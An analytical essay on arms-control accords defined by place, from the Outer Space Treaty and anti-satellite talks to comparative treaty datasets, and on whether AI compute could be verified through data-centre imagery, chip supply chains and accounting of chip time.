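On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty took effect, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a "fractional orbital bombardment system", or FOBS. The weapon would enter orbit about 100 miles up and fire a braking rocket, usually before completing one orbit. The warhead would come down about three minutes later, some 500 miles further on. It could avoid some American warning radars by flying low or approaching from the south, and McNamara thought it was meant to catch American bombers on the ground. He was not very worried, because the weapon would be less accurate than an ordinary missile and new radars could detect it.

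In the US Department of Defense's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), a reporter asked about the agreement on weapons in space. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit", and that a fractional orbit therefore did not violate the agreement.

The word "full" does not appear in Article IV. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, objected the next day in a memo that the National Security Council staff filed with the US Department of Defense transcript. In his view, an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down early. At an altitude of 100 miles, that speed is about 7.8 kilometres a second, and a circuit takes about 88 minutes. A FOBS would therefore be in orbit within minutes of launch by Welsh's definition, but not by McNamara's unless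 it completed a circuit.

Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff preferred to argue instead that the tests broke no rule because there was no evidence that they carried nuclear warheads, and the treaty did not prohibit developing or testing a system that could carry them. He thought the drafters had wanted to stop states from stationing bombs overhead as a threat in peacetime, and had deliberately avoided the question of missiles that pass through space. He also advised his colleagues to play down the distinction between partial and full orbits, because the Soviet system could clearly fly several orbits. He did not think anyone had worked out what to do if it did so with no sign of what was on board.

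The State Department went further than Keeny and told American embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, since the warhead would not complete an orbit. A West German official wondered why the Americans had volunteered an opinion. The Space Review attributes the lenient interpretation mainly to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the administration cared about far more than space weapons.

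The problem was the verb, as with "emplace" in the Seabed Treaty, not the location. SALT II later banned fractional orbital missiles by name, but it never came into force. When President Putin presented a new missile in 2018 that could take the same southern route, the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with its new weapons but did not mention the Outer Space Treaty.

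### The anti-satellite talks

Vaynman and Volpe, who compare 24 technologies, argue that space technology changed around 1970 in ways that left little prospect of further agreements. Before then, they consider its military uses easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology little integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Afterwards, they consider the two uses hard to tell apart and the technology widely used in both.

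| | 1957 to 1970 | After 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of purpose | Orbit and radio signals often revealed what a satellite did | The same satellite might serve soldiers and civilians |
| Conversion to a weapon | Slow, because most satellites had one function and could hardly manoeuvre | Quick, because a craft that can dock with a satellite can also damage it |
| Military use | A few strategic tasks, such as watching missile sites | Navigation, targeting and communications for ordinary forces |
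| Civilian use | Science and exploration | Communications, shipping, mapping and much else |

The contrast was slightly less sharp in practice. Soviet engineers built their first spy satellite, Zenit, on the capsule that carried cosmonauts, although they had to redesign it to hold the cameras steady. Still, an American intelligence analyst showed in 1969 that a careful reader of Soviet press announcements could usually work out a new satellite's purpose.

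Agreeing on a ban had become much harder by 1978, when the Carter administration opened talks on anti-satellite weapons. Negotiators struggled with what they called residual capability, the ability of a spacecraft built for another purpose to attack a satellite. The main example was the Space Shuttle, which the United States would soon start flying. Its crews would be able to approach, repair and retrieve satellites, in principle including those of other countries. The Soviet Union wanted the shuttle on the list of anti-satellite systems. The Americans regarded it as plainly civilian but had no good way to prove that they would never use it as a weapon. They in turn suspected the Soviet Union of hiding anti-satellite weapons. The talks ended in 1979 without an agreement.

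Starting in 1981, the Soviet Union proposed new treaties, including a ban on weapons of any kind in orbit. The United States rejected them before any real bargaining began. President Reagan told Congress in 1984 that a country that regularly practised docking, as the Soviet Union did, could use it as cover to develop a spacecraft that blew up beside another country's satellite. He said that checking for this might mean letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft, which would put military secrets at risk and might also interfere with civilian uses. Further talks from 1987 to 1989 met the same objections.

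### Détente or technology

Other scholars, including James Clay Moltz and Brendan Green, put more weight on politics. Détente, the period of better relations between the superpowers in the 1970s, collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and both sides became more afraid of falling behind in nuclear weapons.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. The first anti-satellite talks had stalled before the invasion, and in June 1979 the two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles that could be counted by satellite. In 1987 they signed the missile treaty that let inspectors into each other's bases, but they still could not agree about space. The Outer Space Treaty dates from early 1967, before détente had properly begun and while American aircraft were bombing the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam. Bad relations explain the early 1980s well, when the two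 sides agreed on almost nothing, but they don't explain why agreements on space lagged behind those on missiles when relations were better.

A third explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that governments wanted the weapons. Harrison (2010), in *Space and Verification*, blames the treaty's weak effect partly on the major powers' preference for freedom of action. From 1983 Reagan promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, and at the 1986 Reykjavik summit he refused to confine its testing to the laboratory. His administration therefore had good reason to emphasise how hard a ban would be to verify. Much of what Vaynman and Volpe cite in their case study for the 1987–89 talks comes from the 1984 report to Congress, which was a public defence of a position the administration had already taken.

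Technology and desire are also hard to separate, because both changed when satellites became useful to ordinary armed forces. This made satellites harder to inspect safely, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, but it also made them much better targets. The two bans also differ in that the superpowers gave up a weapon neither had deployed in 1967, whereas by 1978 the Soviet Union had an anti-satellite weapon and the United States was developing one.

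The ABM Treaty of 1972 included a ban on space-based missile defences. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty with the earlier successes, although it came after 1970. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could build such defences at the time, so banning them may have been easy for the same reason as banning orbital bombs.

Verification was probably a real obstacle in all of these talks. The best evidence is the 1978–79 round, when both governments were willing to limit other weapons. But even a perfect way to inspect satellites might not have produced a treaty in the 1980s. Defining a ban by location helped with only part of the problem. "In orbit" was clear enough to make a ban easy to state, despite some argument over borderline cases, but whether anyone could see a violation depended on what satellites looked like and what else they could do.

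Gleason (2024) thinks American policymakers are too quick to call space agreements unverifiable, and suggests that whether an agreement can be verified depends on its terms, the available technology and how much the parties trust each other. Some terms are easier to monitor than others. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling for the same restraint. Such a test leaves a cloud of debris that other countries can track, so they can detect a violation without having to decide whether the space shuttle is a weapon. However, the promise is voluntary and still allows states to own the missiles.

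### When one bomb is enough

In February 2024 the chairman of the US House intelligence committee, Mike Turner, publicly warned of a secret threat, which turned out to be a Russian nuclear weapon for attacking satellites. The Biden administration said the weapon would be based in space and would violate the Outer Space Treaty, as The Strategist's *A nuclear sword of Damocles in orbit* recounts. Russia denied planning this. By the reasoning American officials applied to FOBS in 1967, Russia could legally develop the weapon on the ground and would break the treaty only by putting it into orbit.

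That April, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to go beyond Article IV by calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia complained that the draft left out other weapons, and it offered its own text against placing weapons of any kind in space. Russia's text received seven votes in May, two short of the nine it needed.

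The alleged weapon undermines the reasoning that made the treaty acceptable in 1966. Officials were then thinking of bombs aimed at the ground, and a few of those would have added nothing to a large missile force. But a single bomb aimed at satellites could do enormous damage, and the Johnson administration admitted it might not find one that was hidden. When the United States exploded a nuclear bomb in space in 1962, the blast and the radiation it left behind damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and large parts of space remained hazardous to spacecraft for five years. More than 10,000 satellites are now in operation.

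In the spring of 2025, a Russian satellite in an unexpected low orbit caused alarm in Washington and Brussels. Cardellini Leipertz (2025), in *The Verification Gap in the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, notes that officials later toned down the most sensational claims, but that space law gave them no means of settling the question. In May 2026, diplomats and experts met in Geneva to discuss how states could verify compliance with Article IV without reopening the treaty. One difficulty, according to Secure World Foundation, one of the organisers, is that an observer would have to distinguish a bomb from the nuclear power systems that some satellites may lawfully carry. Even a complete ban on nuclear weapons therefore carries a risk of false alarms.

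Satellite tracking would not be enough to verify the ban on placing nuclear weapons in outer space. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* notes that only a handful of countries can do it well, so others might not believe their reports. Tracking also identifies objects in orbit without verifying compliance. The report describes the most promising approach as states using their own practice, declarations and openness about what they launch to build up a customary right to verify.

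Article IV does not cover conventional weapons in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile defence that includes interceptors in orbit, which Article IV would allow because they would not be nuclear. The ABM Treaty would have forbidden them, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and left out anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. China and Russia had left verification to a possible later protocol. Such a protocol would be hard to write because companies and governments are now developing spacecraft to refuel satellites and clear debris, and some of this equipment could also be used as a weapon. For example, a British-led mission tested a net in 2018 and a small harpoon in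 2019 for catching debris, and either could also disable a working satellite.

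## Whether accords defined by place do better: comparative data

Each of the four accords has several possible explanations, so their histories alone can't show how much the boundary contributed. A comparison that includes failed attempts and agreements unrelated to place might. The CNAS study of arms control since antiquity is a good place to start. It lists 44 efforts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, with a verdict on each. An effort counts as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if there was no signed agreement or a few states broke the rule.

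### Sorting the record by scope

CNAS lists these efforts by date. The table below sorts them by scope, and some of the classifications are arguable. An effort counts under place if its restriction applies only inside a named area or environment. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* likewise groups demilitarisation with denuclearisation because both apply to geographical areas. The other four categories are kind, quantity, capability and use. A ban on a weapon's spread, or on all use of it in war, counts under kind, and a limit on a missile's range counts under capability. The use category covers only rules that leave the weapon lawful for some purposes or against some targets.

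The table leaves out seven pre-modern efforts, most of them religious or domestic laws. The "Held" column includes efforts with verdicts such as "generally successful, with some exceptions". The next column covers efforts that CNAS calls short-lived, mixed, partly successful, superseded or collapsed.

| Scope | Efforts | Held | Held partly or for a time | Failed | Which did not fully hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
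| Place | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Kind | 19 | 14 | 3 | 2 | Exploding bullets (1868), bombs from balloons, conventional arms exports; gas shells (1899) and a proposed submarine ban failed |
| Quantity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Interwar navies, missile defences, conventional forces in Europe |
| Capability | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Intermediate-range missiles, missile exports |
| Use | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Incendiary weapons; bombing undefended cities, submarine warfare and the 1980 landmine rules failed |

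The six efforts under place are Antarctica, weapons of mass destruction in space, weapons on the Moon, the seabed, nuclear-free zones and nuclear tests. All six held, compared with 17 of the other 31, or 55 per cent. Luck could produce this result, though not often. If the 23 successes had fallen at random among the 37 efforts, the chance that all six place-defined ones would be among them is

C(23,6) / C(37,6) = 100,947 / 2,324,784 ≈ 4%

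where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The result depends on how a few doubtful cases are classified. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe counts as a limit on quantity because it capped tanks and aircraft, but the caps applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals. The 1907 rule about "undefended" cities counts as a limit on use because a city's status depended on its defences, but a city is also a place. If both count as limits on place, six of the eight accords in that group held, and the chance of doing at least that well by luck rises to about 34 per cent.

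Two of the successes are also weaker evidence than they appear. The entries for the Moon and the ban in orbit both rest on the Outer Space Treaty, and the entry on nuclear tests combines the 1963 treaty with regional zones and the complete ban of 1996. If the Outer Space Treaty counts once and nuclear tests move to another category, 67 per cent of place-defined efforts held (four of six), hardly more than the 60 per cent of others (18 of 30).

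There is better evidence that place-defined accords last. The Antarctic, space and seabed treaties are all still in force, while none of the four quantity limits survives in full. CNAS attributes the collapse of three of them, on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces, to the end of the two-power world. It rated the fourth, on nuclear arsenals, a success in 2022, but New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. A limit on numbers fixes a balance of power, and *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study by William Lippert, points out that such limits adapt badly when alliances change. The treaty on conventional forces balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved before the treaty took effect. A ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed doesn't depend on such a balance, so it doesn't become unfair when a country changes sides.

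### Europe's demilitarised zones

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) provides a useful second comparison because its data include several zones that failed. It scores agreements between European rivals since the First World War, mainly by how long they lasted, but with allowance for context. An agreement gets 0 if it lasted under ten years, 0.4 for ten to twenty, and 0.6 if it lasted longer but then broke down. It gets 1 if it is still in force, grew into a similar agreement, or became unnecessary because the rivalry ended.

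| Agreements | Average score with this feature | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Demilitarised a particular area | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Limited national forces by quantity or type | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Demilitarised zones did no better than other agreements. The published averages seem to include one more successful agreement among the zones than Lippert's own list does. Using that list, zones average 0.62 and other agreements 0.67, which reverses the published order. Some agreements are hard to classify. The Montreux Convention of 1936 restricts warships in the Turkish Straits, but Lippert does not count it as a zone because it regulates passage rather than the forces a state may keep in the Black Sea.

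Limits on national forces did noticeably worse, especially between great powers. The Washington and London naval treaties and the Anglo-German naval agreement all scored 0.4 or less. This matches the pattern in the CNAS table, though the two sources cover some of the same treaties.

The successful zones include the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard in the Arctic and the Åland Islands in the Baltic, both demilitarised since the 1920s. The failures include the Moscow Treaty of 1940 between Finland and the Soviet Union, which lasted a year, and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, which restricted heavy weapons along the line of contact and failed despite the presence of more than 1,000 international monitors and staff. An island has a more obvious edge than a front line, which may help explain the difference, but the two sides in Ukraine were also fighting over the land itself.

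Even an island's coastline gives limited protection. Lippert gives Svalbard a perfect score of 1 in one table because the parties have never fought over it, but notes in another that Germany and the Allies clashed there during the Second World War because of its strategic importance. The treaty survived but did not keep the war out. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia also scores 1, although Russia violated several of its terms. The scores are a better measure of whether an agreement survived than of whether states obeyed it.

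### Zones that states refused

Both datasets consist almost entirely of agreements that states reached or restraint they practised. The proposed submarine ban is one of the few exceptions. A fair success rate would also count rejected proposals. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* provides a better basis for that count because its dataset covers all the agreements proposed since 1945 and records when each took effect, if it did.

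Two Cold War proposals failed despite having clear geographic limits. In October 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed banning nuclear weapons from Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states. A fuller version of the plan included ground and aerial inspection. The United States and its allies rejected it because they relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies and didn't want to treat East Germany as a legitimate state.

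In 1977 and 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their military presence in the Indian Ocean. They disagreed about whether to include forces such as American missile submarines and bombers, and the United States broke off the talks over Soviet involvement in the war between Ethiopia and Somalia. The ocean was easy to name, but the two governments still had to agree on what their navies would give up, and a war elsewhere could still end the talks.

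Adding these two failures lowers the record of place-defined efforts from six successes out of six to six out of eight. But the other categories would also need their failed proposals added, including the anti-satellite talks. CNAS counts restraint over anti-satellite weapons as a success because neither superpower deployed many of them, even though every negotiation failed. Whether an effort failed can therefore depend on whether the test is a signed agreement or restraint in practice. The Rapacki Plan failed both tests, since it was never agreed and nuclear weapons stayed in Germany.

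Several successful agreements had no geographic boundary. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missile everywhere. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the superpowers had discussed removing these missiles from Europe while each kept 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia. Because the missiles were mobile, the Soviet Union could have moved them back towards Europe in a crisis. A worldwide ban was easier to verify than a geographic limit, since any such missile would be a violation wherever someone found it.

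The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession and production as well as use, and CNAS considers it generally successful despite some violations. The protocol on blinding lasers has also held. The 1997 landmine ban has a more mixed record. By 2022, its members had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. Limits on a kind of weapon can work without being tied to a place, but states may abandon them once they want the weapon again.

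### Why the easy places come first

States don't choose at random where to ban weapons. Lippert's study describes peacetime demilitarisation as suited to areas that a state does not need for its own security but would not want a rival to hold. Such areas are likely to stay quiet with or without a precise boundary. So if accords defined by place do better, the reason may be the places chosen rather than the precise boundaries. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

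An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a limit holds 90 per cent of the time when states have little use for the weapon and 40 per cent of the time when they want it badly, and that the boundary makes no difference. Suppose also that eight in ten place-defined limits concern something states hardly want, compared with three in ten other limits. The success rates would then be:

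- Place: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%
- Other: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%

Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that geography had helped a great deal. The CNAS table also gives 55 per cent for efforts not defined by place, but its gap is 45 points, compared with 25 here. Selection of this strength would therefore explain a little over half of the real gap. Luck could explain the rest, because six limits that each had an 80 per cent chance of holding would all hold about a quarter of the time.

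Separating the two causes would require comparing limits on things that states wanted equally. CNAS's table doesn't allow this because it doesn't score each weapon for military value. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholars whose work it builds on, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as perhaps the most important influence on whether states will accept a limit. Some bans by kind also look more successful because states had little use for the weapons. The successes there include bans on saw-toothed bayonets and on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, neither of which any army needed to win a war.

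International borders are a slightly cleaner test, because neighbouring states can't avoid sharing a border. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, David Carter and Hein Goemans (2011) studied new borders created in the twentieth century. Borders that followed older administrative lines led to fewer territorial disputes than other new borders, and those disputes were much less likely to become military confrontations. An old provincial boundary may cut across open fields, but people on both sides already know where it runs and have organised their courts, taxes and roads around it.

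This fits Schelling's idea that a line works because each side expects the other to recognise it, and suggests that a line can gain this recognition through use as well as geography. But the evidence is observational, and governments may have found old boundaries easiest to keep where relations were already good. Borders also divide territory between states, whereas an arms control line requires both states to stay out of an area or leave certain weapons behind when they enter.

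### What a larger database can and can't answer

More agreements would help only if the data recorded the right things. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 during a two-day research event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted the agreements by who checks compliance:

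1. An independent body has access and verifies what states report.
2. States report on themselves, and nobody verifies it.
3. States can raise concerns with each other.
4. There is no oversight.

Agreements with no oversight were the largest group, at nearly 40 per cent. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues infer that verification requires trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this moment has passed.

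The count is informative, but it does not fully support the explanation. Tefera and colleagues include the missile agreements of the 1970s among their examples of independent inspection, although the superpowers monitored those with their own satellites. The 40 per cent figure is also not a failure rate, because an agreement may work well without oversight. The 1963 test ban and the interwar naval treaties, for example, had no inspectors.

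The Alva Myrdal Centre first released its dataset on nuclear agreements in 2024 and extended it in 2025. *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists four parts: the agreements, the weapons and facilities they restrict, how states verify them, and how the agreements relate to each other. The charts in the Centre's *AMC Data* show when states joined and left agreements, but none of them sorts agreements by geographic scope. *AMC Data* also gives no count of place-defined accords to compare with the rest.

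### Telling military from civilian technology

A different approach is to compare the technologies that states try to limit. Vaynman and Volpe cover 24 technologies, including space technology, that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They count five of these twice because the technologies changed so much, which makes 29 episodes. They rate each episode high or low on distinguishability and on integration.

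The ratings correspond to the two requirements in Coe and Vaynman's model. If military and civilian uses look alike, the other side needs more information to detect cheating. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors who collect that information will also see many things outside the agreement. This gives four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Modest prospects, with limits on inspection: air defence, aeroplanes, helicopters, airships, armoured vehicles, artillery, explosives, cruise missiles, early drones, modern firearms, lasers, machine guns, ships, railway guns, submarines, torpedoes |
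| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biotechnology before 1953, early firearms, rockets before 1970, hypersonic vehicles | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 |

Rockets are an example of a technology that moved between these groups. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made the missile talks easier, independently of better satellites, and cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence could readily tell the two apart. Both developments probably helped, but their effects are difficult to separate because they happened at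 about the same time.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses outside its own field. In 1967 West German officials worried that international inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, yet they raised no concern about the rest of the country's defences. The government could accept intrusive inspection because it exposed only a small part of what the country wanted to protect.

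### Geography as a limit on inspectors

These accords also use place to restrict where inspectors may go. The Korean Armistice of 1953 limited new weapons, but inspection teams could count them only at designated ports of entry. The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel confined checks to particular zones. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted where inspections could happen and how long they lasted.

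These arrangements eased fears of espionage without confining the weapons to one place. An inspector at a Korean port could count aircraft as they arrived without learning what was in the country's bases. But restricted access also helps a cheat, who can bring weapons in by another route. The method suits objects that are large enough to count and must pass through a few known points.

### The forecast for AI

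Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies with the worst prospects for arms control. They think military systems will look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose hidden in the code, and that armies and companies will use AI so widely that inspections would reveal too much. They call these obstacles insurmountable and suggest limiting behaviour instead.

The evidence behind this forecast is qualitative. Vaynman and Volpe published a code book and case studies, but they still had to judge which feature mattered more when a technology scored high on one and low on another. Of the 29 episodes, 22 fall in the two middle groups, where a forecast of "modest prospects" is consistent with either success or failure. Only the other seven test the forecast strictly, and two of those cover the same technology, space, before and after 1970.

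The group with the worst prospects also includes an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which covers biotechnology after 1953. CNAS calls it generally successful with some exceptions. Vaynman and Volpe think it supports their theory because it has no working means of verification. That is a fair criticism of the convention, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. If agreements without verification don't count against the theory, its prediction is only that states won't reach agreements they can verify.

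The data are also limited because they exclude technologies that only improve or support weapons, such as electricity, engines and communications. AI is at least partly a technology of this kind. In a quick coding of the excluded examples, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, the same ratings they expect for AI. They left such technologies out mainly because arms control is about managing weapons. Including them would also have exaggerated how often technology itself prevented an agreement, because states had seldom seen much benefit in limiting them. The same caution applies to the forecast for AI, because governments that came to fear a catastrophe from it would have a reason for restraint that they never had with engines.

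Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, makes a similar forecast based on a different comparison. She compares technologies that have a direct physical effect, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, to information technologies, such as the internet and automation. The first group produced several binding treaties, while the second had at best informal cooperation, and she expects artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities) to follow the second. Some cases in each group don't fit this pattern. Dumbacher puts autonomous weapons in the physical group, though they are covered only by a non-binding declaration. Radio is in the information group, yet states have binding rules that divide the spectrum by frequency. States follow those rules largely because interference would spoil everyone's broadcasts, and rivals in an arms race may lack such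 a shared interest.

Both forecasts treat AI as a single technology. A narrow AI agreement would require a part of the technology that, like uranium enrichment, outsiders could observe and states could open to inspection without exposing everything else they use AI for.

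## Data centres as places: what can be seen of AI from outside

Large data centres are the nearest thing AI has to a territory. They cover a lot of land and use as much electricity as a city, and companies build the biggest in under two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that works mostly from public sources, ranks them in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by IT power, the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

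| Site | Estimated IT power, November 2026 | Range if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 megawatts | 740 to 1,450 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 megawatts | 680 to 1,320 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 megawatts | 590 to 1,150 |

The ranges in the last column reflect Epoch's own judgement that about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain. Colossus 2 was still first in September. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

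The biggest sites are also becoming harder to overlook. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Measuring a building by its fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. They look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site can use:

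IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, its cooling estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same data.

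Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies usually need a permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. Analysts had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts.

Company announcements are less reliable than satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares the two for sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and finds inconsistencies at both. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in 2024 that satellites were of limited use because they could not easily show the number or type of chips. The Federation accepts that the images do not show the chips inside a building, but considers them good enough to check construction and estimate capacity roughly.

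Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a good start for a public database of a technology people often describe as invisible. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where permits are often online. Smaller sites are harder to find in any country. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants could probably find more.

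Analysts can also study sites in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to that of 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

### What the site is doing

Observers can use a site's size to estimate the most computation it could carry out. If the Horinger chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days, they would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations. Huawei might use those operations to train one large model, to train a hundred small ones, or to answer customers' questions, and the satellite image would be the same in each case. Epoch often cannot tell which company is using a site, because AI developers rent computers from other companies on secret terms.

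Power is also an unreliable measure of computing capacity. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but, by Epoch's estimate, only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, presumably because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Anyone who estimated Horinger's capacity from its power, assuming the same chips as Colossus 2, would get a figure about two and a half times too high. Seismologists made a similar mistake when they applied values for Nevada's rock to Kazakhstan.

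Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and financial models can also use a lot of power for long periods. No published study gives the rate of false alarms when observers try to detect AI training from power use alone. Classifiers that combine power use with network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but researchers have not systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. These classifiers distinguish training from other computing, but an inspector would need to tell forbidden training from permitted training.

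### The factories behind the chips

The factories that make advanced chips are better candidates for monitoring than the buildings that use them, because there are so few. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the supply chain:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory.
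- Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Inspectors at a few factories could in principle count every chip as it left, much as a sensor at one production site could check for banned missiles. A rough public count already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data in which analysts traced over three-quarters of frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the company that owned them, though knowing who owns a chip does not always show where it is.

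China is building its own chip supply chain, which inspectors in Taiwan could not monitor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computation per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives an overall lead that falls from roughly 200 times to 100. Chinese production would therefore still be small in 2028, but a treaty between the United States and China would need inspectors in Chinese factories too. Ansari warns that chip-making may become less concentrated in about the time it takes to develop the best monitoring tools.

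### Data centres and an empty continent

| Test | Antarctica | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Can both sides state the line in the same words? | Yes, "south of 60° South" | Only by convention |
| Can one side see a crossing without intrusive access? | Usually, apart from equipment with both civilian and military uses | It can see the building but not a forbidden training run |
| Does the line keep its meaning as technology changes? | Yes | Less so as chips improve and training spreads across sites |
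| What do states give up? | Little | Possibly a lead in a technology they value highly |

Even the boundary of a single data centre is a matter of convention. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are less than ten kilometres apart and have the same operator or hardware owner. Negotiators could easily agree on a definition like this, as they agreed on twelve miles for the seabed.

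Seeing a violation is much harder. A missile launcher in Antarctica is a violation in itself, because nobody has a lawful use for one there, but 100,000 AI chips in Texas have ordinary commercial uses. The same chips can train a forbidden model one day and run a translation service the next, and they look the same either way. The satellite dishes that worry Western governments in Antarctica pose the same problem, but most equipment there does not.

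### Accounting for the chips' time

Most proposals try to close this gap by accounting for the chips and their use. Inspectors first count the chips at a site and make sure none leave. The owner then declares what the chips did and for how long, and the inspectors check enough of those declarations to show that too little chip time is left for a forbidden run.

A data centre running 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of that time, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A training run that needed all 10,000 chips for the full 90 days could not fit into that remainder, but the unexplained time at 20 such sites would together be enough for one. How much unexplained time is acceptable therefore depends on how well separate sites can work together.

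Researchers have proposed several ways to check the declarations:

- Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match.
- Network taps could record the data that pass between chips, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the declared work adds up to the site's total activity.
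- The chips could produce attested records, which are logs with a cryptographic signature that an owner cannot forge without breaking the chip's security.

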